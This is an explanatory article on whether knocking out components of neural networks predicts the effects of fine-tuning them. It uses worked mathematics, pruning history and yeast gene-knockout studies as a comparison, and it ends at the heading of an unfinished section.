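# Does knocking out one component of a neural network predict what fine-tuning it will do?

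## What are ablation and fine-tuning, and why expect one to predict the other?

Ablation and fine-tuning are two ways of changing a trained neural network. In an ablation, or knockout, a researcher switches off one part of the network to see how its behaviour changes. The change is temporary, and the network learns nothing from it. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the network further on new data, which changes it lastingly. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use ablation mainly to find out what each part does. Some have also used the results to decide which parts to retrain, which assumes that removing a part and retraining it have related effects.

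### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets their values. The network makes a prediction on an example, and a formula called the loss function turns the error into a single number, the loss. The training program then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter alone increased slightly. It uses the gradient to move every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples many thousands of times.

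A language model takes text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. One run of the calculation from input to output is called a forward pass. It starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, several components compute results from the vector and add them to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They say a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream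 by a matrix of weights, and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so a head working at the last word can fetch information from a name ten words earlier. MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces a number that depends on how well the stream matches a certain pattern, then adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers often study, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP layer. That makes 156 components, not counting neurons separately.

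After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, which are raw scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A final formula, the softmax, rescales the logits into probabilities. If $x_0$ is the starting vector, $o_c$ the output of component $c$, and $W_U$ the last matrix, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_0 + \sum_c o_c\Big) W_U .$$

Knockouts are appealing because each component adds one term to the stream, and a researcher can delete that term and look at the result. But later terms depend on earlier ones. A head in layer 5 reads a stream that already includes everything from layers 1 to 4. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that components affect each other across layers and positions only through the stream. Deleting an early term therefore changes the input, and possibly the output, of every later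 component.

### Switching a component off

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output during a forward pass and lets the rest of the calculation continue. Methods differ in the replacement they use. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, as if the component had added nothing. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference texts; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes that average over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input.

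*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component's output. A head may add nearly the same vector on every input, and later components may depend on that vector. Setting the head's output to zero then gives those components inputs unlike any they received in training, so performance can collapse even if the head played no part in the task under study. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation is harsher than mean ablation. In its experiments, a pruned model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

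How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports results for both methods on the 1 per cent of units most involved in each of a series of grammatical phenomena. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero, the losses in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all the usual methods on a single scale, where +1 is the component's normal signal, 0 is no signal either way and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Zero and mean ablation fall at different points on this scale for different prompts, so two researchers who both report knocking out the same head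 may have removed different amounts of what it does.

Activation patching is a related but more controlled method. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves every component's output, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's output replaced by its saved Louvre output. The researcher measures how far the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the procedure for each component. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment identifies components that process landmarks and leaves out those that, for example, detect that the text is in English, whereas zero ablation would not distinguish between them.

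Patching a component's Louvre output into the Colosseum prompt is resample ablation, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. It finds components that are necessary for the model to answer "Rome". Denoising patches the Colosseum output into the Louvre prompt instead, and finds components that are sufficient to bring "Rome" back. The two methods can identify different components as important.

All of these procedures end in a number for each component. Let $M$ be some measure of the behaviour, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". The score of component $c$ on input $x$ is the drop in $M$ when a replacement $\tilde{o}$ takes the place of its output:

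$$s_c = M(x) - M(x \mid o_c \leftarrow \tilde{o}).$$

Suppose $M$ is 4 in an ordinary run. If replacing one head's output lowers $M$ to 1, that head scores 3. If replacing another head's output lowers $M$ to 3.9, that head scores 0.1. Averaging these scores over many prompts gives a ranking of the components. From here on, "knockout score" means any ranking of this kind.

Measuring every score directly takes at least one run per component. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how Paul Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for the 144 heads of BERT, an early Google language model, and found that most heads contributed very little. For models with hundreds of thousands of neurons the direct method is hopeless, so researchers estimate. The usual shortcut is attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient of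 $M$ with respect to that output:

$$s_c \approx (o_c - \tilde{o}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial o_c}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) are enough to estimate every component's score at once. The estimate assumes that $M$ responds linearly to the replacement.

Removing a few components can sharply reduce one ability while barely affecting others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes setting five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B to zero. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 41 points, its arithmetic score by about 60, and its general ability score by 1. Mean ablation gave similar results. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, with a wide spread between trials, and each of the other scores by less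 than 3. Such results encourage researchers to talk about circuits, sets of components that together carry out a behaviour, and to wonder whether a developer could retrain the arithmetic circuit without changing anything else.

### Retraining only some of the parameters

Fine-tuning works like the original training, except that it starts from already trained weights and normally uses far less data. In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change. Training under a mask changes only chosen parameters. The program computes the gradient as usual, then sets it to zero for all the others. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small extra matrices whose product is added to them.

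Full fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities, because the data for the new task do nothing to preserve them. Engineers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting. Milder side effects, meaning unintended changes in behaviour, are harder to spot because someone has to think of testing for them.

Locate-then-tune is meant to avoid such damage by choosing the mask with a knockout score or a similar measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, describe two steps, which are to find the components critical to the target task, then freeze the rest and train on the target data. A score belongs to a component's output, but a mask has to list weights, so the scores must be converted. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for work on circuits, scores the attention heads and MLP components, keeps a top share of them, and converts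 these into the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the method to image models. It estimates each component's score by comparing an image with a copy whose small square patches have been shuffled, and trains only the selected components.

Fine-tuning only selected components is appealing because a developer may want to change one behaviour and leave the others alone. For example, they may want a model to forget how to culture a dangerous pathogen but still be able to teach biology (this is called unlearning). They may also want to correct one outdated fact, or add a skill without making the model worse at translation. Training fewer parameters can also save computing time. Interpretability researchers have some pride at stake too, since their explanations of a network would be much more valuable if they could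 guide changes to it.

Freezing guarantees that the frozen weights stay the same. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) writes this as a hard constraint that every weight outside the critical set changes by exactly zero. But the developer cares about behaviour, which can still change. A frozen component still takes its input from the residual stream, so if a retrained head in an earlier layer writes something new there, the frozen component may produce a new output. The same paper adds that a trained weight often serves several purposes at once, so adjusting it for one task disturbs others.

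### Two predictions

The case for locate-then-tune rests on two separate claims about what a knockout score can forecast.

Prediction 1: Training the components with the highest knockout scores on a behaviour is the best way to change that behaviour.

Prediction 2: Training components whose removal leaves other behaviours intact will leave those behaviours intact.

Prediction 1 is intuitive. If a handful of heads do most of a model's arithmetic, they seem like the ones to train to improve or erase that ability. Testing whether they are the best choice requires a comparison with a mask of the same size whose components are picked at random. Beating full fine-tuning is not enough, because any small mask restrains training to some degree. Prediction 1 also has a limit, which Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe in *Beyond Static Interpretability*. A knockout can only reveal mechanisms that already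 exist. A model may have no such mechanisms for an entirely new task, and the scores may then lead the developer to freeze the parameters needed to learn it.

Prediction 2 is bolder than Prediction 1 and matters more for safety. The reasoning is roughly that if French translation survives the removal of a head, it doesn't depend on that head, so changing what the head does shouldn't affect it. But a knockout only tests the loss of the head's current contribution. It doesn't directly test what happens when the head contributes something different. Prediction 2 can also fail when Prediction 1 holds, because the best place to change a model's arithmetic might also be one where training damages its French translation.

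If the predictions fail, the two main likely causes are compensation and interaction. When a component is knocked out, others may take over part of its work within the same forward pass, which is known as self-repair. The knockout score then understates what the component normally does. Interaction means that the effect of changing two components together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which either of two components is enough to produce the right output. Corrupting either one alone has no effect, but corrupting both removes the behaviour. Testing one component at a time would therefore make both look unimportant, and fine-tuning usually changes many components at once.

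Geneticists have disabled single genes for decades, and they have long had to explain why an organism sometimes does well without one. They have also altered, weakened and drugged the products of many of the same genes, so genetics lets us compare the effects predicted from a knockout with the actual effects of a subtler change.

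## What do ablation and fine-tuning each measure, mathematically?

Calculus gives one approximate formula for the effect of removing a weight and another for the effect of training it. The two formulas differ even for a model too simple to have self-repair or interactions, so Prediction 2 can fail when neither is present.

### Two formulas from one expansion

Let $f$ be a number describing a behaviour the developer wants to keep, such as the logit for the correct word in a French translation. Let $L$ be the loss on the fine-tuning data. Both depend on all the network's weights. If each weight $\theta_p$ changes by an amount $\delta_p$, a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a known point, gives the change in $f$ as

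$$\Delta f \approx \sum_p \delta_p\, \partial_p f + \tfrac12 \sum_p \sum_q \delta_p \delta_q H_{pq}.$$

Here $\partial_p f$ is the sensitivity of $f$ to weight $p$, or how fast $f$ changes as that weight alone increases. $H_{pq}$ is how fast this sensitivity changes as weight $q$ alone increases. The Hessian is the matrix of all the $H_{pq}$.

Zeroing weight $p$ means setting $\delta_p = -\theta_p$ and leaving every other weight alone. One term from each sum survives:

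$$\Delta f_{\text{ablation}} \approx -\theta_p\, \partial_p f + \tfrac12 \theta_p^2 H_{pp}.$$

A knockout score records the drop in $f$, so it is this quantity with the sign reversed. One step of training changes every weight by $\delta_p = -\eta\, \partial_p L$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. To first order,

$$\Delta f_{\text{training}} \approx -\eta \sum_p \partial_p f \cdot \partial_p L .$$

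Under a mask, the sum runs only over the weights that training may change.

Both formulas contain the sensitivity $\partial_p f$. Ablation multiplies it by the weight's current value, while training multiplies it by the new task's gradient. A weight can therefore have a low knockout score either because $f$ is insensitive to it or because the weight is already close to zero. Only low sensitivity is a reason to think that training the weight is safe, and the score alone doesn't show which reason applies.

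The ablation formula multiplies weight by gradient, which is also why neither weight size nor gradient alone predicts damage well. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) combines the two and finds a tiny set of parameters whose removal makes a language model collapse. Ranking parameters by size alone or by gradient alone misses many of them.

The same mismatch affects whole components. A head that adds almost nothing on French text will score close to zero for French under zero ablation, but it could still add a lot after training.

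### A model with two weights

Suppose a model computes $y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with $w_1 = 5$ and $w_2 = 0$, and its developer wants to keep its output on a side input, $(1, 2)$, which is $5 \times 1 + 0 \times 2 = 5$. Zeroing $w_1$ lowers this output to 0, but zeroing $w_2$ changes nothing, so a developer relying on Prediction 2 would conclude that $w_2$ is safe to train.

Suppose we now train the model for one step on a new example with input $(0, 1)$ and target 1, using the loss $\tfrac12 (y-1)^2$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The model outputs 0, so its error $y - 1$ is −1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the matching input, which gives 0 for $w_1$ and −1 for $w_2$. Each weight changes by −0.5 times its gradient, so $w_1$ stays at 5 and $w_2$ rises to 0.5. After this step, the output on the side input is $5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6$.

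| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value before training | 5 | 0 |
| Sensitivity of the side output | 1 | 2 |
| Change in side output when zeroed | −5 | 0 |
| Gradient of the new task's loss | 0 | −1 |
| Change in side output from one training step | 0 | +1 |

The whole side effect comes from $w_2$, the weight that appeared irrelevant under ablation. Freezing $w_1$ would not have helped, since training never moved it. More training makes the side effect worse, because each step halves the remaining error on the new example, so $w_2$ approaches 1 and the side output approaches 7.

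Compensation can't explain this result, because the term $w_1 x_1$ stays the same whether or not $w_2$ is ablated. Interaction can't explain it either, because zeroing both weights changes the output by −5, the sum of the separate effects. The mismatch arises because ablation moves a weight from its present value to zero, while training moves it to a different value. Mean ablation and resample ablation would fail here too, because $w_2 x_2$ is zero on every input, so its mean and any value resampled from another input are also zero.

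The result is similar when $w_2$ is close to zero. With $w_2 = 0.01$, a knockout would change the side output by 0.02 and the training step would change it by 0.99. LoRA is a common example in practice. In its standard form, one of its two added matrices starts at zero, so deleting both before training has no effect. All of the change LoRA makes to a model, including any side effects, therefore comes from parameters whose knockout score was zero before training.

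### Do larger weights move further in training?

The example is contrived in that the new task's gradient falls entirely on the smaller weight. Existing research on real updates gives little support to the idea that training usually moves large weights further than small ones. If it did, knockout scores might still be a fair guide in practice.

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) notes that each weight then moves by about the learning rate, $\eta$, per step. A weight of 0.001 therefore moves about as far as a weight of 1, but changes about 1,000 times as much relative to its size.

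Rounding can make training favour small weights further. Many developers store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. Unless the training program also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, such as a 32-bit one, updates smaller than half a gap are lost. Shiromani calculates that, without such a copy, weights larger than roughly 256 to 512 times the learning rate never change. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, that froze about 90 per cent of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. Only the smallest weights could still change, and these tend to have low knockout scores.

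Which weights fine-tuning changes also depends on the training method. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. It examined "principal weights", the largest entries in a simpler approximation of each weight matrix. In earlier experiments, disturbing these weights sharply damaged reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning disproportionately changes them, whereas reinforcement learning changed them less often than chance would predict and changed small weights more often. Rounding partly explains why small weights changed more often.

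Zhu and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model under several masks. Training only the principal half of the weights gave the worst result. Training only the small and non-principal weights, about 70 per cent of the total, closely followed ordinary training and reached similar accuracy. This counts against Prediction 1, at least for reinforcement learning, because the weights that do most damage when disturbed were the worst to train. The evidence is indirect, though, because Zhu and colleagues chose the principal weights for being large in a particular sense, not by a knockout score.

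Methods for choosing which weights to fine-tune differ on whether larger or smaller weights should score higher. *GD-FPS* (2025) multiplies a weight's size by the size of its input on the new task, much as an ablation score would. *GEM* (2025) divides the gradient by the weight, so the smaller of two weights with equal gradients scores higher.

### How training on one example changes another

The one-step formula can also group the side effect by training example instead of by weight. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this version to study how learning one response changes the probability of others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives it in full. After one step on example $x_u$ with correct answer $y_u$, the log-probabilities on an observed example $x_o$ change by

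$$\Delta \log p(x_o) = -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

$G$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target. $K$ multiplies the gradients of the logits on one example by those on the other, so it tends to be large when both outputs depend on the same weights in similar ways. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The last term is an error that shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

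The two-weight model has no softmax, so $A$ is 1. $K$ is the dot product of the two inputs, $(1,2) \cdot (0,1) = 2$, and $G$ is the error, −1. The predicted change is $-0.5 \times 2 \times (-1) = 1$, as before. The calculation uses the value of $w_2$ only to work out the error on the new example.

A large $K$ between unrelated examples means that learning one will disturb the other. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may explain a kind of hallucination that grows during fine-tuning, in which a model answers question A with phrases or facts from the training answer to question B. Testing the model's components one at a time before training would not reveal this effect, because it depends on the pair of examples.

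The formula describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. Ren argues that the first-order part dominates over short runs when the learning rate is small, but acknowledges that higher-order terms can matter over long ones. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. That stability would help the formula rank side effects over longer runs, though it could still get their size wrong.

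### When several weights change together

As the changes accumulate, the second-order sum becomes important:

$$\tfrac12 \sum_p \sum_q \delta_p \delta_q H_{pq}.$$

It matters even sooner if $f$ is the loss on a task the model has learned as well as it can, because the loss is then at a minimum. Every sensitivity $\partial_p f$ is therefore zero, and the first-order term vanishes.

The sum has diagonal terms, where $p$ and $q$ are the same weight, and cross terms, where they are different weights. A cross term is zero unless both of its weights change. Knocking out one weight at a time therefore measures no cross terms, no matter how many weights the researcher tests.

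The two-weight model shows this if we measure its side behaviour by the error $E = \tfrac12 (y - 5)^2$ instead of by its output. On the side input, $H_{11} = 1$, $H_{22} = 4$ and $H_{12} = 2$. Suppose training on some other data raises $w_1$ by 1 and $w_2$ by 0.5. Either change alone would raise the side output to 6 and the error to 0.5. Together they raise the output to 7 and the error to 2, which is twice the sum of the separate effects on the error. If $w_1$ had fallen by 1 instead, the two changes would have cancelled, leaving no error. So whether weights interact can depend on how a researcher measures the behaviour.

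Researchers who prune networks, deleting weights to make them smaller, ran into cross terms decades ago. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to predict how much the training error would rise if they deleted a weight, without testing each deletion. They assumed that the network was at a minimum, which removes the first-order term, and that cross terms were negligible. Each weight's score is then

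$$s_k = \tfrac12 H_{kk}\, \theta_k^2,$$

the second-order part of the ablation formula. They tested it on a network with 2,578 parameters that read handwritten digits from postal codes. Deleting weights in order of this score did much less harm than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the scores predicted the actual error well until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30 per cent. After that the real error rose above the prediction, partly because cross terms grow disproportionately as deletions accumulate and partly because of terms beyond the second order.

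Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, calculates the best adjustment of all the remaining weights after each deletion. Its score is the rise in error after that adjustment:

$$s_q = \frac{\theta_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}},$$

where $H^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian. If there are no cross terms, this reduces to the score in Optimal Brain Damage. But Hassibi and Stork found large cross terms in every problem they tried. In a nine-weight network that had learned XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), the two methods picked different weights to delete. After the deletion chosen by Optimal Brain Damage, no amount of retraining brought the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and needed no retraining.

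In the two-weight model, Optimal Brain Damage gives $w_1$ a score of 12.5, exactly the rise in error when $w_1$ is set to zero. But if $w_2$ can adjust, raising it to 2.5 restores the side output to 5, and removing $w_1$ doesn't increase the error. So a high knockout score doesn't establish that the part is necessary for retraining either. It only measures how much the error rises when the part is removed and everything else stays fixed.

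These early networks were tiny, but cross terms are also large in the fine-tuning of modern language models. Shiromani studied released checkpoints of three open model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much each training stage changed next-token probabilities on web, chat, mathematics and code text. For each update, Shiromani computed the full second-order sum, then flipped the signs of the individual weight changes at random. On average, the flips cancel the cross terms and leave only the diagonal terms.

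The full sum was about 3 times the diagonal part for supervised fine-tuning and typically 400 to 600 times for reinforcement learning. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it averaged about 1,700 times, ranging from 489 to 9,844. By this second-order estimate, applying each weight's actual change on its own and adding up the results would account for about a third of the effect of supervised fine-tuning and typically less than a thousandth of the effect of DPO. Single-weight ablations should do worse, since they also change each weight by the wrong amount.

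This matters less for Prediction 2, for two reasons. First, Shiromani's measure includes intended changes as well as side effects. Second, knocking out a whole head removes all its weights together, so the result includes the cross terms among them. Scores for heads may therefore miss a smaller share than scores for single weights, although they still miss the cross terms between heads.

### Protecting weights by their sensitivity

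Elastic weight consolidation is an older attempt to prevent side effects, and it uses the weight's movement where a pruning score uses its size. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, add a penalty to the loss when training on a new task B after an old task A:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2 .$$

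Here $\theta^*_i$ is the weight's value after task A, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect that task. The Fisher information $F_i$ measures sensitivity and equals the second derivative $H_{ii}$ near a minimum. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more sensitive weight.

If a weight moved all the way to zero, its penalty (with $\lambda = 1$) would equal its Optimal Brain Damage score, but the two differ for any other movement. In the two-weight model, the springs have stiffness 1 for $w_1$ and 4 for $w_2$, so the penalty protects $w_2$ more strongly, even though its knockout score is zero. When training raises $w_2$ to 0.5, the penalty is $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$, which equals the rise in the side error.

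Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. Ordinary training on a new task quickly damaged performance on the old ones. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task. Penalizing changes to each weight according to how sensitive the old tasks were to it reduced the forgetting and still let the network learn the next task.

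In another experiment, they trained a network to play the video game Breakout and added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on the less sensitive weights did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the measure was informative. But when they confined the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to the measure, it did as much damage as the noise concentrated on less sensitive weights. They concluded that the method is "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant".

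Leaving out cross terms can also steer a developer away from weights that solve both tasks. In the two-weight model, the weights $(3, 1)$ would do so, giving 5 on the side input and 1 on the new one. Reaching them requires lowering $w_1$, which has the high knockout score. If a developer freezes $w_1$ to protect the side behaviour, the model can't learn the new task without changing that behaviour. Training on the new example alone wouldn't lead to $(3, 1)$, but adding a penalty that includes the cross terms would.

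### When would a knockout score predict well?

The formulas agree best when fine-tuning changes each trained weight by the same fraction of its value. If $\delta_p = -c\,\theta_p$, then training is a partial ablation, and its first-order effect is $c$ times the sum of the separate first-order ablation effects. Fine-tuning that mostly weakens an existing mechanism might come close to this uniform scaling. A developer who wants a model to stop using a circuit therefore has more reason to trust knockout scores than one who wants to teach it something new.

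The behaviour must also respond almost linearly over the whole distance from the component's present output to its replacement. Knockouts are large changes, while Shiromani found that released DPO updates moved the weights by only about a thousandth of their size or less. If the response curves sharply over that distance, the knockout's effect is a poor guide to the slope at the start. Cross terms among the trained parts must also be small, or the researcher has to change those parts together. The scores must stay valid as the weights move, which is why Chen and colleagues, in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, extrapolate them along the path of training.

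A developer who can compute gradients for both tasks doesn't have to rely on these conditions. In *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, Chen, Yang and Wu (2026) score each weight by multiplying its gradient on the fine-tuning data by its gradient on a validation loss, which includes a term for abilities the model already has. This product is the weight's own term in the one-step training formula, and they add a correction for diagonal curvature. On models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, masks chosen this way gave the best average balance between learning and retention among the parameter-selection methods they compared. Their practical version ignores cross terms, but it would have given $w_2$ a large score for its effect on the side output, whereas a knockout gives it a score of zero.

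## Why do some gene knockouts show no effect?

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for a protein. Proteins carry out most of a cell's tasks, from digesting sugar to copying DNA. To make a protein, the cell copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), then reads the mRNA from one end until it reaches a stop signal. A mutant is an organism with a changed gene, and a knockout is a mutant made with the aim of destroying the gene's function. Genes sometimes duplicate during evolution, leaving two related genes, called paralogs, that may still do much the same job.

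Geneticists use knockouts much as interpretability researchers use ablations. They remove a part and see what goes wrong, and often nothing does. *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* (Giaever, Chu and colleagues, 2002) described a collection of baker's yeast strains, each lacking a different gene. Of the 5,916 genes deleted, 1,105 (18.7 per cent) were essential, meaning that yeast could not grow without them on a rich medium containing glucose. About 15 per cent of the surviving strains grew slowly, at 12 to 90 per cent of the normal rate, so roughly seven deletions in ten had no clear effect on growth.

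Two-thirds of yeast's non-essential genes encode proteins that resemble proteins in other organisms, so these genes probably persisted because they do something useful. Yet the reasoning in Prediction 2 would imply that most yeast genes are safe to change, because deleting them appears harmless. Geneticists suggest that a deletion may look harmless because another gene does the same job, the laboratory conditions don't require the gene, other genes in that strain mask the loss, or the cell responds to the mutation by changing how active other genes are.

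### When another gene does the same job

If two genes can do the same job, a cell can survive the loss of either. Giaever and colleagues found that 8.5 per cent of non-essential yeast genes had a related gene elsewhere in the genome, compared with only 1 per cent of essential genes, which fits this explanation. But more than nine in ten non-essential genes had no such relative, so related genes can explain only a minority of the deletions that yeast survives. The project left out about a hundred genes that were too similar to others to target separately, but that is too few to change this conclusion.

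To look for backups directly, geneticists remove two genes at once. Let $f_a$ be the growth of a strain without gene $a$, as a fraction of normal growth, and let $f_b$ and $f_{ab}$ be the growth of strains without gene $b$ and without both. Costanzo, Baryshnikova and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Landscape of a Cell*, assume that unrelated deletions multiply. If one deletion reduces growth to 0.9 and another to 0.8, the strain lacking both should grow at 0.72. A genetic interaction is the departure from this expectation:

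$$\varepsilon_{ab} = f_{ab} - f_a f_b .$$

If the double mutant grows at 0.3, then $\varepsilon = 0.3 - 0.72 = -0.42$, a negative interaction. If it grows at 0.8, the interaction is positive, at +0.08.

Suppose two enzymes each make the same vital nutrient. A strain missing only one of them grows normally, so $f_a = f_b = 1$, and the expected growth of the double mutant is also 1. If the double mutant dies, $f_{ab} = 0$ and $\varepsilon = -1$. Geneticists call this synthetic lethality. Each deletion alone has a knockout score of zero, and neither result predicts what happens when both genes are missing.

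This definition differs slightly from the one used so far, in which an interaction is a departure from the sum of the separate effects. The two agree if we measure growth on a logarithmic scale, because logarithms turn products into sums, but they can disagree on an ordinary scale. If two deletions each halve growth, the multiplicative rule predicts that the double mutant will grow at 0.25 of the normal rate, and the additive rule predicts 0. A double mutant that grows at 0.25 therefore shows an interaction only under the additive rule.

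Testing many gene pairs required automation. Robots cross a "query" strain that lacks one gene with thousands of strains that each lack another, and researchers estimate the growth of each double mutant from the size of its colony. One early screen crossed 132 query genes with about 4,700 viable deletion strains and found nearly 4,000 negative interactions among about 1,000 genes, according to *Predicting complex phenotype–genotype interactions to enable yeast engineering*. In a 2010 study, Costanzo and colleagues tested 5.4 million pairs using 1,712 query genes and found about 170,000 interactions, or roughly 3 per cent of the pairs. Negative interactions were about twice as common as positive ones.

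In 2016, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues extended the search to most of the genome in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They built more than 23 million double mutants, testing some pairs more than once, and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. A strain can't live without an essential gene, so they used variants of those genes whose proteins partly fail in the heat, and grew these strains at a temperature that slowed their growth without killing them. The average gene had about 100 negative interactions and 65 positive ones.

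Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as non-essential genes. In the 2010 data, genes whose deletion slowed growth more also tended to have more interactions, with a correlation of 0.73. This offers some support for Prediction 2, because it means that genes with harmless knockouts have fewer interactions on average than genes whose loss does damage. But synthetic lethality shows that this average can be badly misleading for a particular gene.

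Redundancy can also give a gene a low count of interactions. Costanzo and colleagues found in 2010 that duplicated genes had fewer interactions across the genome than genes without a duplicate. If gene $b$ can fully replace gene $a$, removing $a$ and a third gene does no more harm than removing the third gene alone. In a family of three interchangeable genes, even knocking out two may look harmless.

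Mice have three related cyclin D genes, which help cells divide. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) describes experiments in which mice lacking one of these genes developed only minimal defects. When researchers removed two, the third became more active in some tissues, and defects appeared only in the others. To rule out such backups in yeast by brute force, a laboratory would have to test every set of three genes. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so there are about 36 billion such sets, compared with about 18 million pairs.

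The backup for a gene is often not a paralog. *Feature Identification of Compensatory Gene Pairs without Sequence Homology in Yeast* examines 9,237 pairs of yeast genes whose joint loss sickens or kills the cell. In 67 per cent of these pairs, the two proteins shared less than 30 per cent of their sequence. An earlier screen, using a looser test, had put the share of unrelated pairs at 98 per cent. A cell may have two routes to the same result that use different proteins. The 2010 screen by Costanzo and colleagues is consistent with this, since only 0.4 per cent of the gene pairs with a negative interaction made proteins that physically attach to each other. The team concluded that most interactions connect separate pathways, some of which back each other up. Searching only for similar parts would therefore miss most backups.

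A negative interaction doesn't prove that one gene can replace another. In the 2016 data, 63 per cent of gene pairs in the same essential protein complex interacted negatively, though neither gene in these pairs can replace the other. The strains had partly working versions of both genes, and a complex with one weak part is less able to tolerate another. Growth tests can also miss genes that do back each other up. *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast* uses interaction scores to measure how well the genes in 494 duplicate pairs back each other up, and notes that this backup may sometimes be too subtle for the screen to detect.

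Sometimes a gene that seems likely to be another gene's backup isn't one. Scanlan and Robin (2024), in *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, studied two related fruit fly genes, *Wallflower* and *Pinkman*. Flies missing only one of these genes developed normally. To test whether each gene compensated for the loss of the other, the researchers bred flies missing both, which were just as likely to reach adulthood.

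### When the laboratory conditions do not require the gene

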